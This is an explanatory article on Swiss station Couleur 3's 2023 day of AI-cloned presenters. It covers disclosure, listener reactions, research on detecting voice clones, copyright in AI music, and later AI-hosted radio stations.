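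In the morning, the station played songs with AI singing voices. A song with an artificial singer can still have a human composer. In 1961, programmers got an IBM computer to sing "Daisy Bell", a song from the 1890s, according to Dire (2024), a Montreal magazine. The magazine's more recent example is "Heart on My Sleeve", which appeared online in the same month as the Couleur 3 broadcast. An anonymous user had made it sound like a collaboration between Drake and The Weeknd, without either artist's consent. With speech-to-speech conversion, a person can write and sing a whole song and use software only to change the voice. It is not known how Couleur 3 made its singing voices or whether they imitated real singers.

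In the afternoon, AI chose existing copyrighted songs. This was the least unusual of the four, because radio stations have used scheduling software for decades. Such software follows the music editor's rules, such as keeping two slow songs apart. Newer systems can compare songs by their sound or by which ones people play together. Spotify had launched an automated DJ earlier in 2023 that combined personal playlists with spoken comments. No account explains which method Couleur 3 used.

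### "Composed almost entirely by computers"

Keaten opened by describing the new music as "composed almost entirely by computers, not people". Further down, he reported Multone's more careful account that AI had composed the tracks at least partially, and some of them entirely. Other people's descriptions of the music differed from both.

| Who | When | Description of the music |
|---|---|---|
| Keaten | April 2023 | New, and "composed almost entirely by computers" |
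| Multone, speaking to Keaten | April 2023 | At least partly composed by AI, some tracks entirely |
| Radio Ink | 2023 | "AI-programmed" |
| Avis d'experts | 2023 | "Musical programming", in a list of what AI generated |
| Kahn's introduction for the Reuters Institute | 2024 | Aggregated and composed by AI |
| Multone, speaking to Kahn | 2024 | Sometimes "partially generated by AI" |

The broadest description cannot apply to the whole day, because Keaten himself reported that the afternoon's music was existing songs. If the change came at noon, AI could have composed music for at most six of the 13 hours. Multone's 2023 wording has the same problem unless he meant only the newly made tracks.

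At 40 minutes of songs per hour and three and a half minutes per song, even six hours would have required almost 70 new tracks. That would have been a large job for about ten people who were also producing the scripts and voices, and nobody has claimed a figure like this.

Multone's 2024 answer is the narrowest, because he said "sometimes" and did not mention wholly generated songs. He was answering without preparation and may have left them out by accident. But the trade descriptions also focus on choosing music. In November 2023, Multone presented the day as "Couleur 3.1" in an online session on playlists and music selection. EBU's *The art of the playlists part 2* (2023) announced the session with the words "Are AI and robots taking over? No way!" Most likely, the station played a limited number of new tracks, mostly made by people and software together, and a much larger number of existing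 songs that software selected.

### How music generators work

Many music generators use diffusion, a method better known from image software. Researchers at the University of California San Diego worked with IRCAM to develop one called MusicLDM, the Music Latent Diffusion Model. It compresses a mel spectrogram, the same kind of sound grid that voice cloning uses, into a smaller set of numbers called a latent.

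During training, the developers add random noise to the latents of real recordings, and a neural network learns to work out what noise they added. For an original value x₀ and a random value ε, the noisy value at step t is:

xₜ = √aₜ × x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) × ε

The number aₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the noise increases. Suppose x₀ = 2, ε = −1 and aₜ = 0.64. Then the noisy value is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) = 1. A network that correctly predicts −1 for the noise can recover the original value, because (1 + 0.6) / 0.8 = 2.

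To make a new piece, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little of it at a time. With no original to recover, the network gradually produces something that resembles the music it learned from. A text description, such as "slow hip-hop with a saxophone", steers each step. A decoder then turns the latent back into a sound grid, and a vocoder turns the grid into audio.

Other generators work more like a chatbot. They convert recordings into audio tokens and predict each token from the ones before it. Long pieces are difficult for this method because a few minutes of audio contain thousands of tokens, and the chorus should still be recognisable when it returns.

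Couleur 3 had few music generators to choose from. Google had described MusicLM, which turns text into music, in January 2023, but did not open it to the public until May. The two best-known song generators, Suno and Udio, came later. Suno launched in December 2023 and opened to everyone in March 2024, and a test version of Udio followed in April, according to Dado's *La musique à l'heure de l'IA* (2025). Both can produce a complete song with lyrics and singing from a short request. Dado wrote that a generative system can make hundreds of pieces in a day. At that rate, a station could now generate the music for Couleur 3's morning in an afternoon, though listening to the results would take more time.

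AI-generated songs have multiplied quickly on streaming services. In September 2025 the French service Deezer reported that 28 per cent of the music it received was entirely AI-generated, according to Euronews' *French streamer Deezer reveals that 28 per cent of music uploaded to* (2025). That was 30,000 tracks a day, three times as many as in February. The count covers uploads rather than plays and depends on Deezer's own detection tool. In October 2026, Radio Actu's *Spotify attaque l'IA* (2026) reported that Spotify had deleted 75 million tracks as spam and removed another 50 million from its recommendations. Although the headline is about AI, people can also upload spam, so the figure is not a count of AI songs.

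Public radio has been more cautious. In 2026, Radio France listed Suno and Udio among the tools its staff may explore and test, not among those in regular use.

### AI music at night on Swiss private radio

Some Swiss stations now use AI-generated music to make radio more cheaply, a purpose Multone ruled out for his experiment. After a tip from a suspicious reader, the news site Nau.ch found that the private stations Radio 1, Grischa and Zürisee were playing AI-generated songs overnight. Janosch Tröhler-Nordström, editor of the music magazine Negative White, discussed the investigation in the magazine's *Swiss radio stations experiment with AI-generated music*. The songs are royalty-free, so they save the stations money at hours when few people listen.

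Some stations already filled the night with royalty-free music by human musicians, so for them AI only changes the supplier. Tröhler-Nordström admitted this but still thought the stations had broken a taboo. He argued that radio plays matter to musicians because streaming pays so little. He wants to prohibit licensed stations from playing AI music, and points out that Radio Grischa received more than 2.8 million francs in broadcasting fees in 2025. His argument is strongest for stations with public funding. He gives no figure for what musicians lose at night, and musicians lose no broadcasting royalties where AI tracks replace music that was already royalty-free.

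SRF (the German-language counterpart of RTS) and the private media group CH Media told Nau.ch that they did not use AI-generated music. RTS must follow the AI regulations that SRG SSR (2026) applies to all its employees.

The private stations and Couleur 3 also differ in how listeners found out about the AI music. Couleur 3 built a whole day around it, while the public learned about the private stations' night programmes only after a reader of a news site became suspicious.

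### Copyright in generated songs

Royalty-free music can still carry legal risk. Negative White reported that SUISA, the Swiss society that collects royalties for composers and publishers, has pointed out that developers trained music models mainly on copyrighted works without the artists' consent. A generated track that is similar enough to an existing song may infringe that song's copyright. SUISA represents the people who would lose income, but the risk it describes follows from ordinary copyright rules.

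Swiss copyright law protects intellectual creations with individual character, and only a natural person can be their author. The generated song therefore probably has no copyright of its own if software composed it without a creative contribution from a person.

| Music | What a Swiss station would have to consider |
|---|---|
| Song composed wholly by AI | Probably no copyright in the song itself, but possible infringement of an existing one |
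| Song composed partly by AI | The rights of the people who wrote or performed the rest, and the same risk of infringement |
| Song with an AI singing voice | The songwriters' rights, and the singer's personality rights if the voice imitates a real person |
| Existing song chosen by AI | The same royalties as for any other song |

A station that saves money by playing only generated music gives up some control. It probably cannot use copyright to stop a competitor from playing the same track. It also cannot easily check a track for infringement, because it does not know which songs the model was trained on, and overnight there may be nobody in the studio to notice a familiar tune.

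## Telling listeners and weighing their replies

People who switch on the radio after a notice has aired don't hear it, so Couleur 3 had to repeat its AI disclosure or accept that many listeners would miss it. Accounts from 2023 and 2024 differ on when the disclosure began, which also affects how to interpret the several hundred messages that listeners sent.

### Every 20 minutes, or from noon?

Keaten reported the day after the broadcast that listeners got a reminder every 20 minutes. He described a soothing, raspy female voice over eerie music. The voice said AI was taking the station "by storm" and left listeners "to unravel what's real and what's fake". Radio Ink and VOA Learning English's *Experiment Puts AI Voices and Music on Radio in Switzerland* gave the same interval, and Radio Ink added that the message asked for feedback by WhatsApp. Tanter wrote that the reminders, like the shows,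 used cloned voices.

These four reports represent fewer than four independent sources, because VOA Learning English adapted Keaten's article, and Radio Ink and Tanter both depended on RTS. Only Keaten described how the reminder sounded, and he did not say what time of day he heard it.

Multone gave his version in the 2024 interview with the Reuters Institute. He said the station "didn't say a lot" at first and waited to see how the audience reacted. At noon it announced that every voice was a clone and that AI had generated every text. When Kahn later asked whether the station had needed a lot of disclaimers, Multone answered "Of course" and then explained why it had done the experiment.

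Multone had no obvious reason to invent a delay that makes his station look less open. The delay also conflicts with a principle he stated in the same interview, that the station has a "contract with our audience" to say when it uses AI. But he was speaking more than a year after the event, and the institute shortened the interview for publication.

The timing of the messages supports the 2023 reports. Hundreds arrived in the morning, shortly after the programming began, according to the Swiss public radio statement that Keaten cited. If the invitation to write was part of the reminder, as Radio Ink reported, the reminder was probably already running. Tanter dated one comment, that AI "definitely doesn't replace humans", to the first several hours. Its writer had either heard an announcement or guessed, which was possible because the presenters sounded odd and ChatGPT was in the news.

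Both versions may be partly right. The station could have played short reminders from 6 a.m. and given a full explanation at noon. Or it could have begun the 20-minute cycle at noon, and reporters assumed that the cycle covered the whole day. The first explanation fits the early messages better and seems more likely, but without a recording or a programme log, neither can be ruled out. If anybody kept the messages from the station's WhatsApp account, their time stamps could settle the question. A 7 a.m. message that mentioned the reminder would show that the reminders had started by then.

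Radio Ink praised the station's "honesty" and contrasted it with the American presenter Drew Carey, who had not been open at first about an AI segment on his show. If Multone remembered correctly, Couleur 3 deserved that praise only for the afternoon. On 9 May, twelve days after the broadcast, its parent company approved a charter that allows clones on air only with a clear announcement (RTS, 2023).

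### What six hours without a label would mean

A reminder every 20 minutes would make 39 over the 13-hour broadcast. If the reminders began at noon, there were only 21, and the first six hours, or 46 per cent of the broadcast, had none.

For somebody who tunes in at a random moment and listens for d minutes, the chance of hearing at least one reminder is:

P = d / 20 for d below 20, and 1 for anything longer

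The table applies this to both versions. The figures in the last column also account for the chance that the random moment falls in the morning, and they leave out the few people who listened through noon.

| Listening time | Reminders from 6 a.m. | Reminders from noon |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes at a random time | 25% | About 13% |
| 15 minutes at a random time | 75% | About 40% |
| 20 minutes at a random time | 100% | About 54% |
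| 7 a.m. to 9 a.m. | 100%, with at least six reminders | 0% |

The reminder's length changes these figures slightly. If it lasted 30 seconds and a listener had to hear all of it, the chance for someone who tuned in for five minutes would fall from 25 to 22.5 per cent.

The noon version was probably worse for listeners than it looks from these percentages, because radio usually has its largest audience in the morning. Someone who listened at breakfast and then went to work could have heard the clones for two hours without learning about them that day.

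Listeners could also hear the reminder without believing it. Couleur 3 is a comedy station, and the message was about digital alter egos broadcasting "without mercy or respite", so a regular listener could reasonably have taken it for a sketch. A plain sentence in a newsreader's voice would have been harder to misunderstand, though less in keeping with the day.

Radio Ink reported that some listeners had believed the broadcast was an ordinary programme until they heard the disclaimer. These listeners were fooled for 20 minutes at most if the reminders began at 6 a.m., but it could have been six hours if the first announcement came at noon. The longer period would be much stronger evidence that the cloned voices were convincing.

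### Several hundred messages

RTS never published the full set of messages or an exact count. Among the few that reached the press, one person found it amazing what the station could do with the tool, and another was stupefied and admitted to being stumped. A listener who said "I sometimes got tricked" still thought there was something weird about the programme. Others complained about the jokes or asked for their humans back.

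One critic called the project a waste of time for a station that receives public money. This objection would apply even if the clones had been perfect. Multone later admitted that the day cost far more than an ordinary one, which supports the objection somewhat, but a public broadcaster can also argue that testing new technology in public is part of its job.

Multone told Keaten that the main feedback, "in 90% of the messages", was that the experiment was cool but lacked a human element. He said listeners could sense that these were robots, and heard fewer surprises and less personality. VOA Learning English instead reported that about 90 per cent of reactions suggested the experiment was a good idea, and that "many" listeners missed the human element.

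Keaten's version is more reliable because he spoke to Multone, while VOA Learning English only rewrote his article. The mistake is easy to understand, since "It's cool, but" contains both praise and a complaint, and quoting only half of the sentence can make the same 90 per cent look like approval or rejection.

The figure looks like an impression. Multone gave it at most a day after the programme, before the on-air discussion planned for Friday, and he did not describe any count. Several hundred people would not have used the same wording, so somebody must have decided which messages belonged together. For example, "Give us back our humans!" fits the second half of Multone's summary but contains nothing about the experiment being cool.

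In 2023 he mostly listed faults in the programme when he described the feedback, but his account had changed by 2024. He told the Reuters Institute that listeners wanted a companion, a human who makes them laugh, and that he was happy about this because a station's only job is to keep people company. Better software might give a clone more surprises and personality, but it cannot make the clone human, so listeners who want a human companion may be disappointed however good the voice becomes.

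### What the messages can and cannot show

A few messages are enough to show that reactions differed. Several listeners reported that the clones had fooled them, while others noticed something wrong. The messages also provide a useful list of complaints, including one about money that a laboratory study of voices would not have produced.

Listeners' messages cannot show how common each reaction was. People who write to a radio station are a small part of its audience, and annoyed people may write more readily than indifferent ones. In an invented example, 50,000 people listen and half of them miss the human presenters. If 1 per cent of that half write in and only 0.1 per cent of the other half do, the station receives 250 messages from the first group and 25 from the second. About 91 per cent of the messages then complain about the missing humans, although the audience is evenly divided.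 With different numbers, the messages could understate the complaint.

Most of the listeners who wrote in probably also knew that they were hearing AI, because the reminder that invited their comments said so. It challenged them to find out what was fake, which encouraged them to listen for faults. Someone who would normally forgive a clumsy link might have taken it as proof of a robot that day.

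RTS received the messages, summarised them and chose which ones to pass on. Multone also liked the result, and said the calls for human presenters were "great". He may have reported the messages accurately, but nobody outside the company has been able to sort them again and check whether the total is near 90 per cent.

The experiment also had no comparison day. Couleur 3's human presenters must also make jokes that some listeners find flat, but no account gives the number of complaints on an ordinary Thursday or mentions a survey of people who listened but did not write in.

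If the first announcement came at noon, as Multone says, the messages sent before then would be the most valuable in the collection, because their writers would have reacted to the programme before hearing it. Comparing them with the afternoon's messages would give a rough idea of how much the announcement changed people's opinions, although different people listen at different times.

### Telling a clone from a person

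Barrington, Cooper and Farid later tested listeners under controlled conditions in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024). They used ElevenLabs, a commercial service, to clone the voices of 220 American speakers from only two short recordings of each person, then ran two studies with 604 listeners in all.

In one study, 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without being told that some of the voices might be artificial. The typical listener answered "same" every time when both clips were real recordings of one person, and 83 per cent of the time when one clip was real and the other was a clone of that person's voice. For two different people with similar voices, whom the researchers had paired by cosine similarity, the figure was only 11 per cent, so listeners were not answering "same" to everything.

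The other 300 people heard one clip at a time and decided whether it was real. They correctly judged about 67 per cent of the real voices and 61 per cent of the clones, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Listeners could therefore mistake a clone for a particular person fairly often and still sometimes recognise that it was fake. Farid co-founded a company that detects AI-generated content, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

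In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found that listeners were even worse at telling clones from human voices. The researchers ran three experiments with 50 British listeners each, using 40 human voices and clones made from about four minutes of speech per person. In the experiment that compared only humans and clones, listeners judged 62 per cent of the human recordings and 58 per cent of the clones to be human.

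A measure called d′ ("d prime") separates the ability to hear a difference from a general tendency to answer "human" or "AI". If H is the share of human recordings that listeners call human and F is the share of clones that they call human, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50 per cent at 0. For the figures above, z(0.62) is 0.31 and z(0.58) is 0.20, so d′ is about 0.1. A d′ of 0 means listeners cannot tell the two apart, and this result was not reliably different from 0.

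Part of the reason is how the researchers prepared the clips. They removed breaths, clicks and background noise from both the clones and the human recordings, and chose human recordings without hesitations, so listeners lost some of the signs of a living speaker. Hearing good clones also made listeners doubt the real speakers. Listeners judged the same human recordings to be human 81 per cent of the time when the other voices were generic AI voices with no human original, but only 62 per cent of the time when the other voices were clones.

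A much larger study, Müller and Choong's *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), points to the same kind of doubt. It collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people who played an online listening game with speech from 138 systems. Players recognised 71 per cent of the fakes, almost the same as in a 2021 version of the game, but only 64 per cent of the real recordings, down from 73 per cent.

Players distrusted real speech more than in 2021, and the newer systems were also harder to recognise. Müller and Choong concluded that people had only grown more suspicious, not worse at hearing the faults of artificial speech, but their figures do not quite support this. If only suspicion had risen, players would also have caught more fakes. With the 2021 ability to tell real speech from fake, a d′ of about 1.2, and the new level of distrust, they should have caught about 80 per cent. They caught 71 per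 cent, so d′ fell to about 0.9.

| Experiment | Listeners | Real voices called real | AI voices called AI | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, single clips | 300 | 67% | 61% | 0.7 |
| Lavan and colleagues, humans and clones | 50 | 62% | 42% | 0.1 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones in a mixed set | 50 | 72% | 30% | 0.1 |
| Müller and Choong, online game | 1,768 | 64% | 71% | 0.9 |

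The d′ values for Lavan and colleagues are averages over individual listeners, while the others are calculated from the overall percentages. The game's value is higher partly because it mixed old and new systems and players learned the right answer after every clip. The share of fakes that players caught fell to 61 per cent for commercial systems alone. Müller also works for Resemble AI, a company that sells synthetic voices.

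Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 16 imitation scam calls to 22 people, who identified 37.5 per cent correctly, a worse score than guessing would give. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. They relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, but the researchers had written the same "uh" and "um" into the scripts for both kinds of speaker. The experiment used only two human speakers and two AI voices, so the result may depend heavily on those four voices. It does show that a producer can easily add the signs people associate with a human speaker.

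None of these figures applies directly to Couleur 3. The clips lasted seconds, while some radio listeners had the clones on for hours, and Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer clips more accurately. Fakes were also easier to spot in spontaneous speech than in speech read aloud. But the laboratory listeners were paying closer attention than people often do with the radio on in the kitchen. Some of the experiments also used voice software newer than anything available in April 2023, and all of them used English speech.

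Probably the most important difference is that Couleur 3's regular listeners knew the five presenters, while people in these experiments heard strangers. Lavan and colleagues, discussing earlier research, noted that listeners give a clone of somebody they know favourable ratings only to the extent that it sounds like that person.

### Hearing a difference without recognising AI

Multone recalled that people knew there was "something strange" about the programme before the station explained it. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, observed something similar when they asked 47 people to mark any artificial passages in 20 recordings, some real, some synthetic and some mixed. The participants detected the fully synthetic speech less often than chance would predict. Yet they rated real and synthetic speech differently when asked how mechanical or expressive each voice sounded.

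A listener can find a voice less expressive without concluding that it is artificial. They might decide that the presenter is tired or has a cold. After an announcement that the voice is artificial, the same listener may feel that they could tell all along. This makes it hard to interpret messages from listeners who told Couleur 3 that the robots were easy to sense, because they may have made the connection only after the announcement.

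*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) summarises an experiment in which listeners spotted about 73 per cent of the fakes in English and Mandarin speech. Hearing examples beforehand improved their performance only slightly. A message like Couleur 3's can tell people that clones are on air, but it probably cannot teach them to recognise cloned voices.

### Does knowing it is AI lower the rating?

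Lavan and colleagues asked listeners to rate how trustworthy voices sounded before telling them that some were artificial. On a scale from 0 to 100, the clones averaged 58.9 and the human voices 57.1, too small a gap to count as a difference.

In *The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors in the acceptance of AI-generated mindfulness exercises*, Diel, Bäuerle and colleagues (2025) used material closer to a programme. They played 18 half-minute recordings to each of 93 people in Germany, some voiced by a professional actress, some by modern AI voices and some by an older text-to-speech system. The recordings weren't labelled, but participants had to guess after each one whether the voice was human.

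People were as willing to use relaxation exercises read by the modern AI voices as those read by the actress, and much less willing to use those read by the older system. This held even when ChatGPT 3.5 had written the text. OpenAI's chatbots of that generation were also available to Couleur 3, so good speech and acceptable writing were possible in principle. But calmly telling people to breathe slowly is easier than presenting comedy, because listeners don't expect a relaxation exercise to surprise them.

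These results suggest that the sound of a good AI voice need not put people off. To test whether knowing that a voice is AI does, researchers have to keep the content the same and change only the label. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes an experiment in which everyone received supportive replies that AI had written, labelled at random as coming from a human or an AI. People rated the replies labelled as human more empathetic, but those who suspected that AI had edited these replies found them less empathetic.

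In that experiment, people were looking for sympathy through written messages. Listeners may want something similar from a radio presenter, if Multone is right that a station's job is to keep people company. They may care much less who chose the next song or read the traffic report, so the same label could have different effects in different parts of a programme.

Erscoi and Kinnunen showed some participants a text that vouched for the origin of a voice recording, and showed others no text. The label had no overall effect on how well participants detected synthetic speech or on how they rated the voices. But with 47 people spread over several combinations of conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. A notice that a voice is artificial might also work differently from a reassuring label.

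General surveys of opinion about AI presenters would not fill this gap. Someone who has never heard a convincing clone may imagine an old satnav voice when answering, and people sometimes keep listening to things they disapprove of. A survey could still measure how many listeners object on principle, for instance because of presenters' jobs, while ratings of a voice could not.

### A test with four groups

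Couleur 3's listeners heard cloned voices and, at some point, learned that they were clones. To separate how much listeners dislike the way cloned voices sound from how much they dislike knowing the voices are cloned, a station would have to vary the voices and what it tells listeners independently.

The station could start by recording a presenter's links for an hour of radio, then have the presenter's clone deliver the same words between the same songs. It would randomly divide volunteers into four groups, two to hear the real presenter and two to hear the clone. Within each pair, one group would hear an announcement that the voice was human, and the other that it was an AI clone. Afterwards, everybody would rate the programme from 0 to 10. The ratings below are invented.

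| | Announced as human | Announced as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Real presenter | A = 8.0 | B = 6.5 |
| Clone | C = 7.0 | D = 5.0 |

The cost of the sound is the average difference between the presenter and the clone under the same announcement:

((A − C) + (B − D)) / 2 = (1.0 + 1.5) / 2 = 1.25

The cost of the knowledge is the average difference between the two announcements for the same voice:

((A − B) + (C − D)) / 2 = (1.5 + 2.0) / 2 = 1.75

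Comparing an ordinary day with an openly artificial one gives only A − D, which is 3.0 points here. This is the sum of the two losses, and listeners' messages could not separate them, however many there were. In this example, knowing that the voices are artificial accounts for more of the loss, so a better clone would recover less than half of it.

The announcement also lowers the clone's rating by 2.0 points but the real presenter's by only 1.5. A gap like this would suggest that people who expect a machine judge its faults more harshly. Equal drops would suggest that they mark down anything called AI by the same amount.

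The test would need a fair number of people. If individual ratings typically vary by about 2 points around the average, and the station wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of half a point, each group needs:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² / 0.5² ≈ 125 people

That makes 500 in total. Detecting a half-point gap between the two costs of the announcement takes four times as many, or about 2,000.

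Couleur 3's clones also read AI-written scripts, which could explain the missing surprises better than the voices do. In a second round, the real presenter could read scripts by the station's writers and scripts from a chatbot, so that listeners could compare them. Using the same hour-long format would avoid the weakness of five-second clips, and recruiting both regular listeners and newcomers would show how much familiarity matters. If the station ran the test through its app, it could also record when people switched off, which may be more reliable than a rating.

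Two of the groups would hear a false announcement. Broadcasting it would mislead the public, so the study would need volunteers who agree beforehand that they might be deceived and who get a full explanation at the end. The presenters would also have to agree again, because Couleur 3 has destroyed its clones and would need to make new ones.

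## The world-first claim and what other stations did

The managers of Couleur 3 claimed two firsts, one for the voices and one for the music. According to Keaten, the "world first" was the use of cloned voices of five real presenters in a one-day experiment. He summarised this claim without quoting anyone making it. Multone told Keaten that the AI-composed tracks were "also a first", but did not say whether he meant for the world, for Switzerland or for Couleur 3.

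The claim about voices is narrower than it sounds. Radio listeners had already heard both an AI presenter and a cloned presenter by April 2023, so no station could then have claimed to be first with either.

### Earlier AI presenters

Synthetic voices had read information on the radio for decades. The US National Weather Service began using a computer voice for forecasts on its own radio network in the late 1990s. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua had already copied a real presenter, Qiu Hao, for a video newsreader it showed in November 2018. But neither system wrote the text it read.

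Futuri (2023), a media technology company in Ohio, announced RadioGPT, a system that combined scriptwriting and speech, on 23 February 2023. The system searched Facebook, Twitter, Instagram and more than 250,000 other sources for topics popular in a station's area. OpenAI's GPT-3 then wrote a script, and a synthetic voice read it. Futuri called the result "the world's first 100% AI-driven radio hosts".

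Part of the announcement closely resembles what Couleur 3 did two months later. According to a passage quoted in Robophilosophy's *The World’s First AI-Driven Localized Radio Content*, stations could choose ready-made voices for one, two or three hosts, or train the system on their own presenters' voices. They could use RadioGPT for certain parts of the day or all the time.

RadioGPT was on offer, but it is less clear what it had put on air by 27 April. In *Robot radio comes closer, with RadioGPT*, Cridland reports finding a live demonstration stream. *RadioGPT creates AI-powered DJs for local broadcasts* describes tests across North America, by then with the newer GPT-4. The University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications' *UFCJC and Futuri Partner to Implement AI-Driven Technology* announced that the college's station, GHQ, would be among the first in the world to use the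 system. The announcement is undated, but it mentions GPT-4, so it was published no earlier than mid-March 2023. None of these accounts mentions a station that had cloned its own presenters.

The American comedian Drew Carey put a clone of his voice on air before Couleur 3's broadcast. He presents *Friday Night Freak-Out*, a music show on the satellite broadcaster SiriusXM. RadioInsight's *Underground Garage To Feature AI Powered Show* dates the AI episode to 24 March, almost five weeks before the Swiss broadcast. ChatGPT wrote the script, and an ElevenLabs clone of Carey's voice read it. The show was advertised as made entirely with AI. In *Drew Carey made a radio show with AI. Fans weren't pleased*, Hardawar (2023) reported that the clone did most of the DJ work, opening the show, introducing songs and recapping what had played.

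Accounts conflict on how openly Carey used the AI clone of his voice. In Radio Ink's *Drew Carey's Warning For Radio After A.I. Goes Awry* (2023), fans notice a choppy, robotic delivery, some ask whether it is AI, and Carey confesses. Radio Ink later used this episode to praise Couleur 3's honesty. But New Jersey Stage's *Drew Carey's "Friday Night Freak-Out" Radio Show on 'Underground Garage'* (2023), an announcement published on 22 March, two days before the show, named both AI products. Perhaps the publicity mentioned the clone and the programme did not. Listeners who had missed the announcement would then have been surprised, but Carey had hidden less than Radio Ink's comparison suggests.

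### Which version of the claim survives

| Version of the claim | Closest earlier case | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| First synthetic voice presenting on radio | US weather radio, late 1990s | No |
| First cloned presenter reading AI-written scripts | Drew Carey, March 2023 | No |
| First system offered for cloning a station's own presenters | RadioGPT, February 2023 | No |
| First day of a station's normal shows presented by clones of five of its own presenters | None known | Probably |
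| First music on radio composed by a computer | Computer-composed music since the 1950s | Very unlikely |

The defensible version of the claim is close to what Keaten wrote. Couleur 3 was probably the first station to have cloned voices of several of its own presenters host its usual shows for a whole day. This can't be confirmed because nobody keeps a register of such broadcasts, and a small station testing RadioGPT that spring could have done something similar without attracting reporters.

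Multone's claim about music is much weaker. Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson of the University of Illinois used a computer to compose a string quartet, the *Illiac Suite*, in 1956 and 1957. It would be strange if no radio station had played this or any later computer composition in the following 66 years. Multone may have meant something narrower, such as new pop tracks that a station had made with AI for its own programme, which could be true, but he would have had to say so.

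Other stations soon announced firsts too, usually for one country. The French group Maison FG added two English-speaking AI hosts, AI.KA and K.AI, to its dance station on 20 November 2023. In WorldDAB's *Maison FG* (2023), the group's head calls it the first in France to try the technology in digital radio. De Boer's *First AI radio show in Switzerland launches in Lucerne* describes "Mike" of Radio Lozärn as the first AI radio host in Switzerland. Mike probably started after Couleur 3's April 2023 broadcast, in which case the claim is true only if clones of human presenters don't count as AI hosts.

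### Later broadcasts

Couleur 3 returned to human presenters after 13 hours. Several later projects ran for longer, and some had no planned end.

| Station | Date | Length | Whose voice | Disclosure | Purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yle, Finland | December 2023 | 20 hours | Clones of the presenters Viki and Köpi | Not known | To show how far the technology had come, as a joke | Ended as planned; the producer said the audience found it funny |
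| OFF Radio Kraków, Poland | 22 to 28 October 2024 | Under a week, out of a maximum of three months | Three invented characters, and an imitation of a dead poet | Yes, but critics found it insufficient | A debate about AI, according to management | Stopped after protests |
| CADA, Australia | Reported in 2025 | Four hours each weekday for six months | "Thy", based on a member of the company's staff | None | A trial of AI audio tools | Exposed by journalists |
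| Radio Lozärn, Switzerland | Start date not known | Three appearances an hour during his show | "Mike", an invented character | The founder discussed it with the press; on-air notices not known | To keep up with the technology | Not known |
| Radio Schaffhuuse, Switzerland | From 1 July 2026 | No planned end known | AI voices; any human originals not known | Not known | Radio for a local news site | On air in August 2026 |
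| SARC-FM, online | From 8 June 2026 | Continuous | Two AI hosts | Not known | AI news without staff | Still running in late August 2026 |

The Finnish public broadcaster Yle came closest to repeating the Swiss experiment. One of its executive producers explained in RedTech that ChatGPT wrote conversations between Viki and Köpi, two popular presenters, and ElevenLabs turned the text into speech in their voices. An outside software company automated the transfer between the two programs so that staff didn't have to copy 20 hours of dialogue by hand.

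Yle's project took far less work than Couleur 3's. Three people finished it in a couple of weeks, which is at most about 6 person-weeks, or 0.3 per hour of radio. Couleur 3 had ten people working for three months, which is at most 130 person-weeks, or 10 per hour. Both totals assume that everybody worked full-time, which is unlikely, and the Finnish one excludes the software company's work. Better tools explain some of the gap, but Couleur 3 also had to imitate five presenters and produce music, and its staff read every script. The Yle producer wrote that people only helped by managing the broadcast equipment, which suggests that nobody edited the dialogue.

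He called the project "basically a joke that lasted 20 hours" and wrote that, in a way, the audience's opinion did not matter, because companies wanted to be among the first to use AI. He left open how a station should tell listeners that the voices are not real people.

CADA, a Sydney station of the Australian Radio Network (ARN), did not tell listeners that AI produced the voice of the host of *Workdays with Thy*, and its website and publicity did not mention it either. The Independent's *Australian radio station secretly used an AI host for six months* reports that the show ran for four hours each weekday. Over 26 weeks that comes to 520 hours, 40 times as long as the Couleur 3 broadcast, although much of it was music.

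The journalist Stephanie Coombes became suspicious because Thy had no surname or biography. Recordings from different shows then revealed that Thy said "old school" identically each time, which a human presenter could hardly do. An ARN project leader eventually acknowledged the experiment in a LinkedIn post, since deleted, describing it as "No mic, no studio, just code and vibes". ARN said it had learned how much value real personalities bring to a programme.

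ARN's audience figures don't support the idea that an AI host quickly drives people away when they don't know about it. WorldDAB's *CADA tops DAB+ listening in Sydney* (2025) reports that the station gained 14,000 listeners in Sydney, mostly aged 18 to 24, in the last survey before the exposure, and that this was its second-best result ever there. The survey covered the whole station, so the increase may have had nothing to do with Thy.

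AI presenting has also become a regular service in Switzerland rather than a special event. Mike, an AI presenter, had two months of off-air training before it began introducing songs on Radio Lozärn, and the station planned to add news and weather. People still made its schedule. The founder, Roger Givel, said the audience found the idea "very cool", though he had an obvious interest in saying so. Mike speaks High German, while presenters on private Swiss German stations usually speak dialect, so local listeners might notice Mike for that reason alone.

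Radio Schaffhuuse went further and relies entirely on AI presenting, Gloor (2026) reported in *Switzerland Today*, a newsletter from the public news service Swissinfo. SARC-FM even runs without supervision. Software finds the topics, writes the text, speaks it, chooses the music and schedules the programme. Januschewsky (2026), in *SARC-FM*, counted 7,368 spoken items in the station's first 82 days, or about 90 a day. The figures come from its developer, Arno Selhorst. Handling errors took more work than the broadcasting itself, which one would expect if, unlike at Couleur 3, nobody reads the scripts first.

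Other projects of this kind include Absolut Radio AI in Germany, which began as an online stream in July 2023 and was planning to go national on digital radio by late 2024, according to ICQ Podcast's *AI Presenter Experiment Pulled From Polish Radio Station After One-Week* (2024). The introduction of AI presenters at OFF Radio Kraków, the Polish station in that headline, led to a dispute about people losing their work.

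### OFF Radio Kraków

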